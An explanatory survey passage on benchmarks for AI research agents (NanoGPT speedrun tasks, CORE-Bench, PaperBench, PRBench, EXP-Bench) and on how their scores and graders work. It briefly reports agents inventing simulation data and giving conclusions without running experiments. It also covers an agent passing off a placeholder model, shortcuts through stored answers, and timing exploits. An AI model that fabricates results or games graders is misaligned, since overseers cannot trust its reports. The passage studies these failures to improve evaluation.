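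Part of the reason may be that each hint describes the difference between two human scripts. Once the agent's script has diverged from the human one, the hint no longer fits it well. A human researcher who knew why each change helped could adapt the change to the new script. This experiment is more informative about long research projects than the average over separate tasks, because researchers on such projects have to build on their own earlier work, including its flaws. However, it covers only one model and three runs.

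### Why two averages rank the models differently

Zhao and colleagues also report the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to a few extreme runs than the ordinary mean.

An erratic agent can beat a steady one on the mean but lose to it on the interquartile mean. For example, an erratic agent might get no speedup in six of eight runs and score 1.0 and 1.4 in the other two. Its mean is 0.3, but its interquartile mean is 0, because that average discards the two highest and two lowest results, including both successes. A steady agent might score between 0.1 and 0.4 in all eight runs, with a mean and an interquartile mean of 0.25.

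Claude 3.7 Sonnet was erratic. It sometimes produced large speedups, but its scripts crashed more often than any other model's, and its interquartile mean was close to 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interquartile mean was also close to 0 because its scripts, though they crashed less often than the other models', didn't implement the faster methods properly. DeepSeek-R1 had a higher interquartile mean than both. The three models' ordinary means are nearly tied when averaged over all combinations of hints and search methods, at 0.18 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini and 0.16 for Claude. The same average is 0.29 for o3-mini, so the paper's remark that Claude's mean was comparable to o3-mini's holds only for some of the settings.

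Which average is more useful depends on whether the agent can identify and discard its failed attempts. In a speedrun, an agent can time its own scripts and keep the fastest, so occasional large successes matter a lot. Agents in AutoExperiment have no such way to pick out their good attempts. Someone who could run only one search would care more about the typical result.

### The same speedup from a different change

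A training time doesn't show how the agent achieved it. One record lowered a setting from 30 to 15 and saved 10 seconds. An agent could ignore the hint, save 10 seconds by speeding up another part of the script, and score a perfect 1.0. That would be a good result for a task without hints, but it isn't a reproduction. Another agent could make the right change, add something slow by mistake, and score 0.

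Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured how similar the agent's code was to the human's. They used a model that converts a script into an *embedding*, a list of numbers in which similar programs should get similar values. They then calculated

$$1-\frac{\lVert e_{i+1}-e'_{i+1}\rVert}{\lVert e_{i+1}-e_i\rVert}$$

where $e_i$, $e_{i+1}$ and $e'_{i+1}$ are the embeddings of the starting script, the next human record and the agent's script. The double bars stand for the distance between two embeddings. The measure is 1 if the agent's embedding matches that of the human record and 0 if the agent returns the starting script.

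The similarity correlated modestly with the FSR. The correlation was stronger for the more detailed hints, as one would expect if agents that followed the hints got the speedup from the intended change. DeepSeek-R1, acting as an LLM judge, estimated what share of the human's important changes each agent had made, and its estimates rose with the FSR too.

This is more reassuring about the scores as a group than about any single score. Some of the agreement arises because scripts with no useful changes score low on both scales. The embedding also measures small changes poorly. When the human changed one number in a long script, the embeddings of the two human scripts are almost the same, so any unrelated edit by the agent can outweigh the change that matters. Reading the code, or undoing the intended change and timing the script again, would be a better check on an individual result.

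The grader also has to check that the reported training time can be trusted. The scaffold reads it from the log printed by the agent's own script, which could in principle do some of its work before the timer starts. Telling the agent not to change the print statements doesn't prevent this, so a careful grader would also time the whole program from outside.

### Remembered records

All 21 records are public, with code and explanations, so contamination is a risk here too. Zhao and colleagues point out that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 failed to reproduce the speedups accurately, which suggests that memory didn't help them much. That argument doesn't apply to a model that scores well. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's knowledge extends to June 2026, more than a year past the benchmark's last record. If such a model did well without hints, a reader couldn't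 tell from the training time whether it had invented the improvements or remembered them.

New records could supply fresh tasks. The LessWrong post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the human record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. Many of the methods behind that drop had appeared only in the competition's repository. But recent improvements are often tiny. A 1.6-second improvement would work well as a test of memory but very poorly as a test of speed, since a 2-second timing error would change the FSR by 1.25.

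*Progress over Points* (2025) instead scores agents on progress beyond the current record. A solution that nobody has found yet can't be in a model's training data, although the model can still combine published ideas from elsewhere. The program must meet a loss requirement, and its training time is the score. The environment shows the agent how long each part of the program takes, such as the optimizer or data loading, and which GPU operations are slowest.

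### Agents in the competition itself

We found no scores for 2026 models on the original 19 tasks. Several teams have instead run newer agents on the competition itself, to try to beat the best human-written program.

*Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations. It made the program's low-level GPU operations more efficient and removed some unnecessary calculations. Two other AI systems, Locus and Hiverge, had already contributed speedups of 0.9% and 1.3%. These are real but small improvements to a heavily optimized program, and none is a new training method on the scale of Muon.

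A newer track of the competition counts training steps instead of seconds. One step is one update of the model's parameters. Entrants can change the optimizer and related settings, but not the model or the data. Counting steps removes hardware timing errors, but a program with fewer steps may take longer if each step involves more work. The competition verifies each record with the average of eight runs to guard against lucky random seeds, according to *Prime Agent* (2026).

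In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect gave two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, about two weeks on this track. After about 10,000 training runs, Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

The agents depended heavily on human ideas for their results. They could read the methods that human competitors were posting, and both agents' final programs used one of these, Contra-Muon. Claude found it only because people had restarted the agent after it stopped working, and the restarted agent looked at the latest posts. In one phase, Prime Intellect allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The company's staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

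The logs show some poor research habits that aren't visible in the final step count. When the agents tried a new optimizer, they didn't always readjust basic settings such as the learning rate, so they may have rejected methods that would have worked. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate came down at the end of the schedule, when the loss would still have improved. The agents kept adding components and seldom tested whether the old ones were still useful. When Claude thoroughly tested removing components and readjusted some settings, its record improved by about 20 steps.

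By August 2026, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* had results from 153 runs with 18 models. It gives the share of the gap that each model closed between a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. This is the FSR with steps in place of seconds. The table shows some of the best runs, and one much weaker result:

| Model and scaffold | Steps after 24 hours | Best result in steps | Gap closed | Length of run |
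|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 days |

The best model closed most of the gap but didn't match the human record, which had improved by almost 400 steps since May. The models are hard to compare because their runs differed in length. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, but it ran for another week. GPT-5.5 finished at 3,234 steps after about a day, but it had reached 2,950 in the May experiment, where it had far more time and could use notes from earlier attempts and the human records. Comparing the 81.7% with the 46% from 2025 doesn't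 measure progress either, because the 2025 agent was following hints to the next record, while the later agent was optimizing freely.

The scaffold affects how agents experiment as well as their final scores. *Prime Agent* describes a scaffold that keeps a programming session open, so that a model can test an idea on a small artificial problem before starting a full training run. DeepSeek V4 Pro created about six times as many of these side experiments per training run in this scaffold as in Claude Code. The comparison covers only 18 runs across all the models and scaffolds.

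Moving a record to unfamiliar hardware is another way to give agents a task without a published answer. In *TrainBridge* (2026), agents adapted the speedrun's fiftieth record, written for graphics processors, to run on neural processing units. After 12 hours, a general coding agent's version trained in 419 seconds on average, while the version from an agent guided by how the program compiles for graphics processors took 283 seconds. Each average covers only three searches, but the gap is large.

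*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses the speedrun to train agents by reinforcement learning, which shifts a model's behaviour towards whatever earns a reward. One version of the reward is the time to reach a loss of 3.28. A model trained on the speedrun may do well on it without being better at other research, even if it has never seen the record-holding code.

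### Anthropic's training-code task

The largest reported gains come from a private test. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, describes a task that the company gives to every new Claude model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

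These figures are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't check them from the article, which includes neither the starting code nor the correctness checks. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't translate into faster training in practice. It considers the comparisons between models and with the human estimate more informative than the 52-fold speedup itself. That seems right, since everyone starts from the same code. The speedrun's recent records leave much less room for improvement, and no agent could make a 96.8-second program 52 times faster just by removing obvious waste.

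The choice of scale also affects how large the progress looks. Suppose the starting code takes 520 seconds. A human who makes it 4 times faster cuts that to 130 seconds, and Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup cuts it to 10. With the human result as the target, the FSR would be 510/390, or 1.31, for Mythos Preview and 0.89 for Opus 4. Compared with the human's version, the 52-fold speedup saves another two minutes for someone who trains the model once, but it lets someone with a fixed computing budget run 13 times as many experiments. Research involves many runs, so the speedup multiple is probably the better measure for it.

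A model can score high on this task and still be weak at research as a whole. The September 2026 system card for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model well below Anthropic's human researchers and engineers in automated AI research. The training-code task supplies a fixed goal and a measure of success, so it doesn't test the ability to choose which goals to pursue. Anthropic's June article reports that Claude still lagged far behind people in that ability.

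## Reproducing the results of whole papers

An agent in the speedrun works on one script and has one number to beat. A whole paper usually contains several experiments, and its results depend on data preparation, settings and many separate runs. Benchmarks for reproducing papers differ in how much they give the agent. In CORE-Bench, the agent gets the paper's code and data and has to run the code and report the results, while in PaperBench it gets only the paper and has to write all the code itself.

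### Running the authors' code: CORE-Bench

Attempts to reproduce a paper's results by re-running its code often fail. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) looked at a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to reproduce machine-learning papers. Of 28 papers that came with code and data, only 18 were fully reproducible.

The team built their benchmark from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code and data in *capsules*, packages that already contain the software needed to run them. They filtered 5,090 capsules down to 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. They kept only code that finished within 45 minutes, gave similar results each time and also ran on their own machines.

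Each paper yields three tasks with the same questions but different amounts of help:

- *Easy*: The agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it.
- *Medium*: The agent gets instructions and a Dockerfile, which is a recipe for building a container with the right software.
- *Hard*: The agent gets the code, the data and the authors' README file. It has to install the software, work out which command to run and then find the answers.

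A question might ask for a model's test accuracy at a certain point in training, or for a correlation shown in a plot. The agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly, and every task has at least one question that the agent can't answer by guessing.

To check the answers automatically, the team ran each capsule three times and computed a 95% *prediction interval*, a range that should contain the result of another run 95% of the time. The textbook formula for three runs is

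$$\bar{x}\pm 4.30\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the three results and *s* is their standard deviation. If the runs give accuracies of 80%, 81% and 82%, *s* is 1 and the grader accepts anything from about 76% to 86%. That is generous enough to let some wrong answers through, but only 17 of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that vary between runs.

In September 2024, the best agent was GPT-4o in CORE-Agent, a scaffold the team had adapted to the benchmark. It solved 60% of the easy tasks, 58% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. On the hard tasks, agents often kept trying to install the same library until they reached the spending limit of $4 per task. Raising the limit to $10 increased GPT-4o's success rate on the practice tasks only from 26% to 31%.

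### How agents solved CORE-Bench

The benchmark's developers declared it solved in December 2025. Their announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on the hard level by running it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The table combines figures from the announcement and the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

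| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Anyone who looked only at the CORE-Agent column would have concluded that Opus 4.5 was worse at this work than Opus 4.1.

Carlini also found faults in the grading. If all three of the team's runs gave the same number, *s* was 0, so the grader rejected answers that differed from that number only by a rounding error. Some questions also had more than one reasonable reading. The team regraded eight tasks by hand and dropped a ninth because its dataset was no longer online. This raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%. The faults had been hard to spot when the best agents scored around 20%, because few agents gave correct answers that the grader could reject. The team regraded only this one agent, so the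 95% isn't comparable with the other scores in the table.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) searched the agents' logs more systematically and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. A typical shortcut was a file in the repository that already contained the answer, so an agent could pass without running anything. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in the corrected version, and several agents with GPT-5.3-Codex or GPT-5.4 solved 38. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score extends down to 91%, so the benchmark can no longer rank the best agents by accuracy.

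The benchmark can still show differences between scaffolds. Opus 4.6 got its perfect score with CORE-Agent, the scaffold that had limited Opus 4.5's score. GPT-5.4, on its medium reasoning setting, solved 51% of the tasks with CORE-Agent but 95% with OpenAI's Codex.

Scores were also high in other fields. On 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, two of the twelve Codex agents solved every task and the weakest solved 84%.

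Nadgir and colleagues then tested whether such an agent saves people time. Five of them reproduced results from 20 papers, using GPT-5.4 in half the sessions and no AI in the other half. Sessions without the agent lasted about 2.1 times as long, and five of those 25 hit the three-hour limit. With the agent, people had to intervene in only 6 of 25 sessions. The study is small, and it measured time rather than correctness, because nobody had established the right answers beforehand.

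Solving CORE-Bench shows that agents can run code that already works. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes the benchmark for its bias towards projects known to be reproducible. Siegel and colleagues chose such projects because checking an ordinary paper can take hours and they needed about a hundred. This excludes papers whose results can't be reproduced and experiments that run for days. The correct answers also come from the code's output rather than the paper's text, so an agent can pass even if the two disagree.

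### Starting from the paper alone: PaperBench

Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded 95% of the time when they repaired a paper's original code, but only 68% of the time when they rewrote it from scratch. The gap was about as large on tasks where some agents repaired the code and others rewrote it.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, requires agents to reproduce 20 papers from scratch, all from ICML 2024, a major machine-learning conference. The agent gets each paper with some clarifications from its authors, and must write and run code for the experiments. It can search the web but may not open the authors' repository or anyone else's replication. The team searched the agents' logs for forbidden addresses and disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

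Each submission must include a script that runs everything. After the agent has finished, the benchmark copies the submission to a fresh machine and runs this script. Only files that the new run creates or changes count as results, so an agent gains nothing by typing the paper's numbers into a table beforehand. A program could still print stored numbers during the new run, and the judge doesn't see the source code when it grades results. The new runs also showed how little the agents had attempted, since their scripts took five and a half minutes on average, though they could run for up to 12 hours.

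### How a rubric tree produces a score

An agent may reproduce some of a paper's results but not others, so PaperBench gives each paper a rubric in the form of a tree. The root is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. It branches into smaller requirements, which keep branching until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The judge marks each of these final requirements, called *leaves*, as passed or failed.

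There are three types of leaf:

- A *code* leaf asks whether the source code appears to implement something correctly, even if it never ran.
- An *execution* leaf asks whether the new run carried out a certain step, such as training a model and recording its accuracy.
- A *result* leaf asks whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper. The finding may be a trend, for example that removing one component lowers the score on every dataset.

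The score then rises through the tree. Each branch gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

$$S=\frac{\sum_j w_j S_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $S_j$ is the score of the *j*-th item below the branch and $w_j$ is its weight. The same calculation at the root gives the score for the paper.

Consider an invented rubric for the paper about cats and dogs, which proposes a new loss and reports that it raises accuracy from 80% to 82%. The tree has two branches:

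| Branch | Leaf | Type | Weight in branch | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods (weight 2) | The code implements the new loss | Code | 3 | 30% |
| Methods (weight 2) | The code implements the old loss | Code | 1 | 10% |
| Experiment (weight 3) | The code measures accuracy correctly | Code | 1 | 15% |
| Experiment (weight 3) | The run trains both models and records their accuracy | Execution | 1 | 15% |
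| Experiment (weight 3) | The new loss gives about 2 points more accuracy | Result | 2 | 30% |

Suppose an agent writes all the code correctly, but the program crashes on the fresh machine. The methods branch scores 1, and the experiment branch scores 0.25 because only its code leaf passes. The final score is (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25)/5, or 55%.

If the program runs but the new loss brings no improvement, the experiment branch scores 2/4 and the final score is 70%, even though the agent hasn't reproduced the paper's only finding. Another agent might misread the paper and use the old loss for both models, so it never tests the paper's idea. It fails the first and last leaves but still scores 40%.

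These scores depend heavily on the weights. If the experiment branch had a weight of 8 instead of 3, the run that crashed would score 40% and the run without an improvement would score 60%. PaperBench's weights are meant to reflect how important each requirement is to the paper, not how hard it is to meet. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid.

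Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors checked it and suggested corrections. The authors also explained details that their papers had left out, and the team passed these on to the agents as clarifications. This reduces the problem of incomplete papers, but the team had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would help, and each rubric took several weeks. The finished rubrics have 8,316 leaves, of which only 566 are result leaves.

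### Testing the judge

Grading a single submission by hand can take an expert tens of hours, so PaperBench uses an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, which grades each leaf separately. PaperBench tested the judge's reliability by comparing its grades with those people gave to attempts at five papers.

They summarized the comparison with the *F1 score*, which combines two quantities. *Precision* (*P*) is the share of leaves passed by the judge that people also passed. *Recall* (*R*) is the share of leaves passed by people that the judge also passed. The formula is

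$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The judge's F1 score was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Its grades matched people's on about five leaves in six. It scored 0.94 on result leaves, 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.72 on code leaves, so it did worst on the leaves where the agents earned nearly all their points.

### Scores on PaperBench

Starace and colleagues published these scores in April 2025:

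| Agent or people | Total | Code leaves | Execution leaves | Result leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic scaffold | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no early stopping | 16.1% | 27.5% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| o1, basic scaffold | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| o1, no early stopping | 24.4% | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Best human attempts (three papers only) | 41.4% | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

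The agents had up to 12 hours, but all models except Claude often stopped early, saying they had finished or couldn't solve some problem. The team built a second scaffold that didn't let them stop early and told them to take one small step at a time. This scaffold helped o1 a lot but made Claude do worse.

Eight people who had a doctorate in machine learning or were working towards one also attempted the reproductions. Three people tried each paper, and only the one who had made the most progress after a week continued. They could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. On three papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it hardly improved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day.

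Even the best human attempts passed only 9% of the result leaves, so low scores on them don't necessarily mean an agent lacks skill. Two days with one graphics processor may not be enough to finish a paper's experiments. A score of 100% may not be realistic either. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original authors' code to get full marks, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs.

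These scores are out of date. The models are from 2024 and January 2025, and the hard level of CORE-Bench went from 21% to solved in about fifteen months. Later PaperBench scores may not be comparable with these, because they may come from a different version of the benchmark. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, used a small part of a cheaper variant that grades only the code leaves. o1 scored 43% on that variant and 24% on the full benchmark.

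### Physics papers: PRBench

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to physics. Its 30 tasks come from more than 20 research groups at Peking University and cover 11 subfields by the paper's count, including quantum optics, nuclear physics and plasma physics. Each task is based on a published paper whose main results come from numerical computation. The agent gets the paper and a list of files to produce, and writes the code from scratch.

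To create the ground truth, a physicist reproduced each paper and saved the results as tables of numbers, which another expert checked. This shows that the task is possible and gives the grader precise values instead of curves in a published figure. A grading agent with access to the physicist's code and results then scores the submission. Obtaining the right numbers counts for 60% of the score, implementing the method correctly for 30%, and identifying the right method and delivering all the files for 5% each. Correct code alone can therefore earn much less than in the invented tree above.

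The best agent in March 2026, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34%. It got 78% for describing the method and 92% for completeness, which means delivering the files, and those two scores contributed a quarter of its total. It got only 43% for the code and 21% for the numbers. The same model scored 28.5% in OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, where four other models scored between 18% and 21%.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for complete reproductions, meaning runs that scored above 90% on all four parts, and found none. Limited computing power is a less convincing explanation here than in PaperBench, because the team chose calculations that finish within a few hours.

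Many of the programs ran without an error message but gave wrong numbers. In one nuclear physics task, the paper's method calculates how the particles in a nucleus affect each other, but the agent solved a simpler equation for a single particle in a fixed field. It got the sizes and total binding energies of the nuclei roughly right, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the tolerance was 0.5 million. A grader that checked only the sizes would have passed the wrong method. In several other tasks, the agent had trouble with its simulation and invented the data.

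### Partial credit or all-or-nothing scoring

PRBench's 34% score could suggest that the agent reproduces a third of the papers, but it fully reproduced none in the same runs. If PRBench had reported only complete reproductions, however, all six agents would have tied at zero, even though the best agent's partial-credit score was almost twice the worst's. Partial credit makes it possible to measure progress while a task is still too hard for any agent to complete.

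All-or-nothing scoring also requires an extremely reliable grader. A PaperBench rubric has 416 leaves on average. If a judge were right about 99% of leaves and its mistakes were independent, a flawless submission would pass every leaf only 1.5% of the time (0.99⁴¹⁶). The actual judge is far less accurate. CORE-Bench can require every answer to be correct because it has only about two questions per paper, most with a fixed answer. Even so, faults in the questions and their grading lowered Opus 4.5's score by 17 points.

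One compromise is a conjunctive score, which requires a few important conditions to be met together. Benchmarks with large rubrics could also report the score on result leaves separately, as Starace and colleagues do in an appendix. That score is a better measure than the total of whether agents can reproduce papers. Claude scored 21% overall but passed fewer than 1% of the result leaves.

### Detailed rubrics or more papers

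Designers also have to choose between detailed rubrics and a larger number of papers, because experts have limited time. Starace and colleagues argue that 20 papers is less of a limitation than it seems, since the rubrics contain thousands of requirements. But results on requirements from the same paper aren't fully independent, since an agent that can't install a library may fail every execution requirement for that paper. The same is true of AutoExperiment's tasks from one repository.

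The scores also vary a lot from paper to paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 5% on one paper and 41% on another. If the 20 papers were a random sample of similar papers, this spread would give its overall score a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of about 2 percentage points. The published standard error is 0.8 points because it covers only the variation between repeated runs. Using 80 papers would halve the error from the choice of papers, but splitting the existing rubrics into more leaves wouldn't reduce it.

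Each rubric takes several weeks to write, so covering 80 papers would be a huge project. Language models could help, but Starace and colleagues found in 2025 that the models couldn't produce reliable rubrics on their own. Better judges might help more, because they could grade broader requirements, so people would have fewer leaves to write. For comparing agents, it would probably make sense to use more papers and check only a few central results in each. Detailed rubrics are more useful for improving an agent, because they show where it went wrong.

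## Scoring a whole experiment on several conditions at once

EXP-Bench gives partial credit, as PaperBench and PRBench do, but it also reports a *conjunctive score*, which credits a task only if several conditions are all met. Each task is a single experiment from a published machine-learning paper, and the agent carries out every step from the plan to the conclusion.

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu et al., 2025) tested seven combinations of model and scaffold. The combinations scored between 10% and 35% on the code alone, but the best scored 0.5% when every part of the experiment had to be right and the code also had to run.

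### One task in detail

In each task, the agent gets a research question, a short description of the method and the paper's code repository. The benchmark masks the scripts that answer the question, along with other files that would give the answer away, and the agent may not read the paper. The agent has to deliver three things:

- a *design*, which lists what the experiment varies, keeps constant and measures
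- the changes to the code
- a *conclusion* that answers the question

One task comes from a paper about vehicles that share their sensor data to detect objects around them. Combining the data requires knowing where each vehicle is, but position estimates are never exact. The task tests whether the paper's system, HEAL, still detects objects reliably when the positions and headings are slightly wrong. The agent adds random errors of different sizes, measures the accuracy each time, and compares HEAL with systems that have no protection against such errors. The original script for this test is missing from the repository, so the agent has to write a new one.

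The reference solution has the same three parts. The experimental design keeps the dataset and the system constant, varies the errors and the way the vehicles' data are combined, and measures detection accuracy. The code part lists 14 requirements, from loading the trained model to saving the results. The expected conclusion, a single sentence, is that HEAL keeps its state-of-the-art accuracy because of three features of its design.

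The agent gets more than a research question. Its instructions specify the error sizes to use (0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres or degrees) and what the script must do. The method description also names the three features and instructs the agent to discuss how they contribute to HEAL's robustness, so an agent could write the expected conclusion without running anything.

The requirements are also a poor test of the conclusion. "State of the art" is a comparison with other systems, but none of the 14 requirements involves running another system, so an agent could meet all of them and still have no evidence for the conclusion.

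Another task, taken from the repository of a speech-recognition paper, requires a small network that recognises the words "yes" and "no" with an error rate below 1%. The expected result is one error in 240 words. This gives the grader a clear target, but the task is hardly a research question, and the paper is about a different network.

### Building 461 tasks from 51 papers

Kon and colleagues used language models for most of the work of making the tasks:

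1. They chose papers from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2024 by looking at citations and at how popular the code was. All 51 repositories had more than 100 stars on GitHub, the website where programmers share code.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the question, the method and the expected result from each paper. It first looked for the main findings, then went through the evaluation sections one at a time, and finally searched the whole paper for details it had missed.
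3. An agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet searched the complete repository for the scripts that answer the question. It already knew the expected result, which made the search much easier. It then turned the scripts into a list of requirements.
4. The pipeline ran the scripts in a clean container and compared the output with the paper. If they disagreed, the task went back to the previous step.
5. A person compared the finished task with the paper and the code.

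This produced 461 tasks with 12,737 separately graded items, or about 28 per task. The fourth step didn't cover some tasks because they had no matching scripts. For those, people checked only that the question was faithful to the paper.

The human check took about two hours per paper at first. Once the pipeline was working well, it took 20 minutes, or just over two minutes for each of a paper's nine tasks. SciReplicate-Bench needed 12 hours per paper for about three tasks.

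In the early drafts, some questions contained their own answers, some tasks told the agent to run a script that the benchmark had removed, and others left out settings the agent needed. Kon and colleagues fixed the problems they found. Two minutes is enough to notice that a question gives away its answer, but probably not that the requirements don't support the conclusion, as in the HEAL task.

### Four scores and their conjunctions

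EXP-Bench grades each submission in four ways:

- *D* (design) is the share of the reference design that the agent's design matches.
- *I* (implementation) is the share of the code requirements that the agent's changes meet.
- *C* (conclusion) is right or wrong, depending on whether the agent's conclusion means the same as the reference.
- *E* (execution) is whether the agent's code runs in a clean container and produces the expected outputs.

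An LLM judge, again o3-mini, decides the first three, and only E comes from running the code. The judge also checks the agent's logs for forbidden behaviour, such as inventing data.

For the strictest score, a task counts only if all four conditions hold. Let $d_i$, $m_i$, $c_i$ and $e_i$ be 1 if the design, implementation, conclusion and execution of task *i* are fully correct, and 0 otherwise. The score over *N* tasks is

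$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i\,m_i\,c_i\,e_i$$

A single 0 makes the whole product 0, so one failed condition costs the agent the task.

The conjunctive score can't be calculated from the four separate ones. Suppose an agent meets each of the four conditions in 80% of tasks. If it fails all four conditions in the same tasks, the conjunctive score is 80%. If the failures are independent, the score is 41% (0.8⁴). If no two failures fall in the same task, the score is 20%.

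Partial credit makes the average design score an even weaker guide to how many tasks were solved. An average of 20% could mean that one design in five is perfect and the rest score zero, or that every design is one-fifth right, in which case no task would count as solved.

### Scores from 2025

Kon and colleagues used two scaffolds, OpenHands and IterativeAgent. IterativeAgent is the PaperBench scaffold that discourages agents from stopping early. In the table, "I·E" is the share of tasks in which the code was appropriate for the experiment and ran. All scores are percentages.

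| Model and scaffold | D | I | C | D, I and C all correct | Tasks executed | E | I·E | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, OpenHands | 18.4 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 420 | 15.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands | 16.0 | 35.0 | 13.4 | 0.7 | 235 | 33.2 | 14.9 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenHands | 20.6 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 237 | 9.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, IterativeAgent | 6.4 | 20.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 111 | 25.2 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
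| Amazon Nova Pro, OpenHands | 18.2 | 19.5 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 56 | 26.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro, IterativeAgent | 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 215 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, OpenHands | 6.8 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 140 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The scores that involve execution cover only some of the tasks, because running the code takes a long time. Kon and colleagues also left out submissions that failed the integrity check. The 0.5% for o3-mini represents two successes in 420 executed tasks, and the 0.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet represents one in 235.

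These success counts are too small to rank the agents. The 95% confidence interval for o3-mini's success rate runs from about 0.06% to 1.7%, and Claude's single success is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Kon and colleagues rank o3-mini first, but Claude was clearly better at writing appropriate code that ran, doing so in 35 of its 235 executed tasks, compared with 12 of 420 for o3-mini.

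The different sets of tasks also explain why Claude's score in reinforcement learning was higher with the requirement that the code run (3.0%) than without it (2.0%). Adding a requirement can't create successes, but the 3.0% covers fewer tasks.

Haiku's code ran more often with the IterativeAgent scaffold than with OpenHands, but its designs and conclusions scored far lower. Kon and colleagues noticed that OpenHands agents often gave plausible answers without running the experiment, which earned them partial credit.

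### Correct conclusions without a working experiment

A correct conclusion is weak evidence on its own, because papers usually report that their method works and an agent can guess that. In computational biology, o3-mini reached the right conclusion in four of nine tasks, but its code ran in only one. So at least three of the correct conclusions came with code that failed when the grader ran it.

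Code that runs isn't necessarily right for its experiment either. Of the 56 programs that the grader executed for Nova Pro in OpenHands, 15 ran, and none of those 15 was appropriate for its experiment. In one attempt at the speech-recognition task, Nova Pro wrote a class with the right name that contains a single simple layer, marked in a comment as a placeholder. The reference network has three convolutional layers, which pick out patterns across time. Python can load Nova Pro's class without an error, but it isn't the network the task requires. Kon and colleagues nevertheless say the agent built the model correctly, so even people who check the code can miss a mock implementation.

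Conjunctions remove many of these empty successes. A plausible conclusion no longer counts if the design is wrong, and a placeholder that runs no longer counts if the code has to meet the requirements. Kon and colleagues added the conditions one after another for executed tasks, and the average score fell at each step:

| Conditions | Tasks that meet them |
|---|---|
| Integrity check | 20.6% |
| Also correct design and conclusion | 3.7% |
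| Also correct implementation | 0.4% |
| Also runs | 0.2% |

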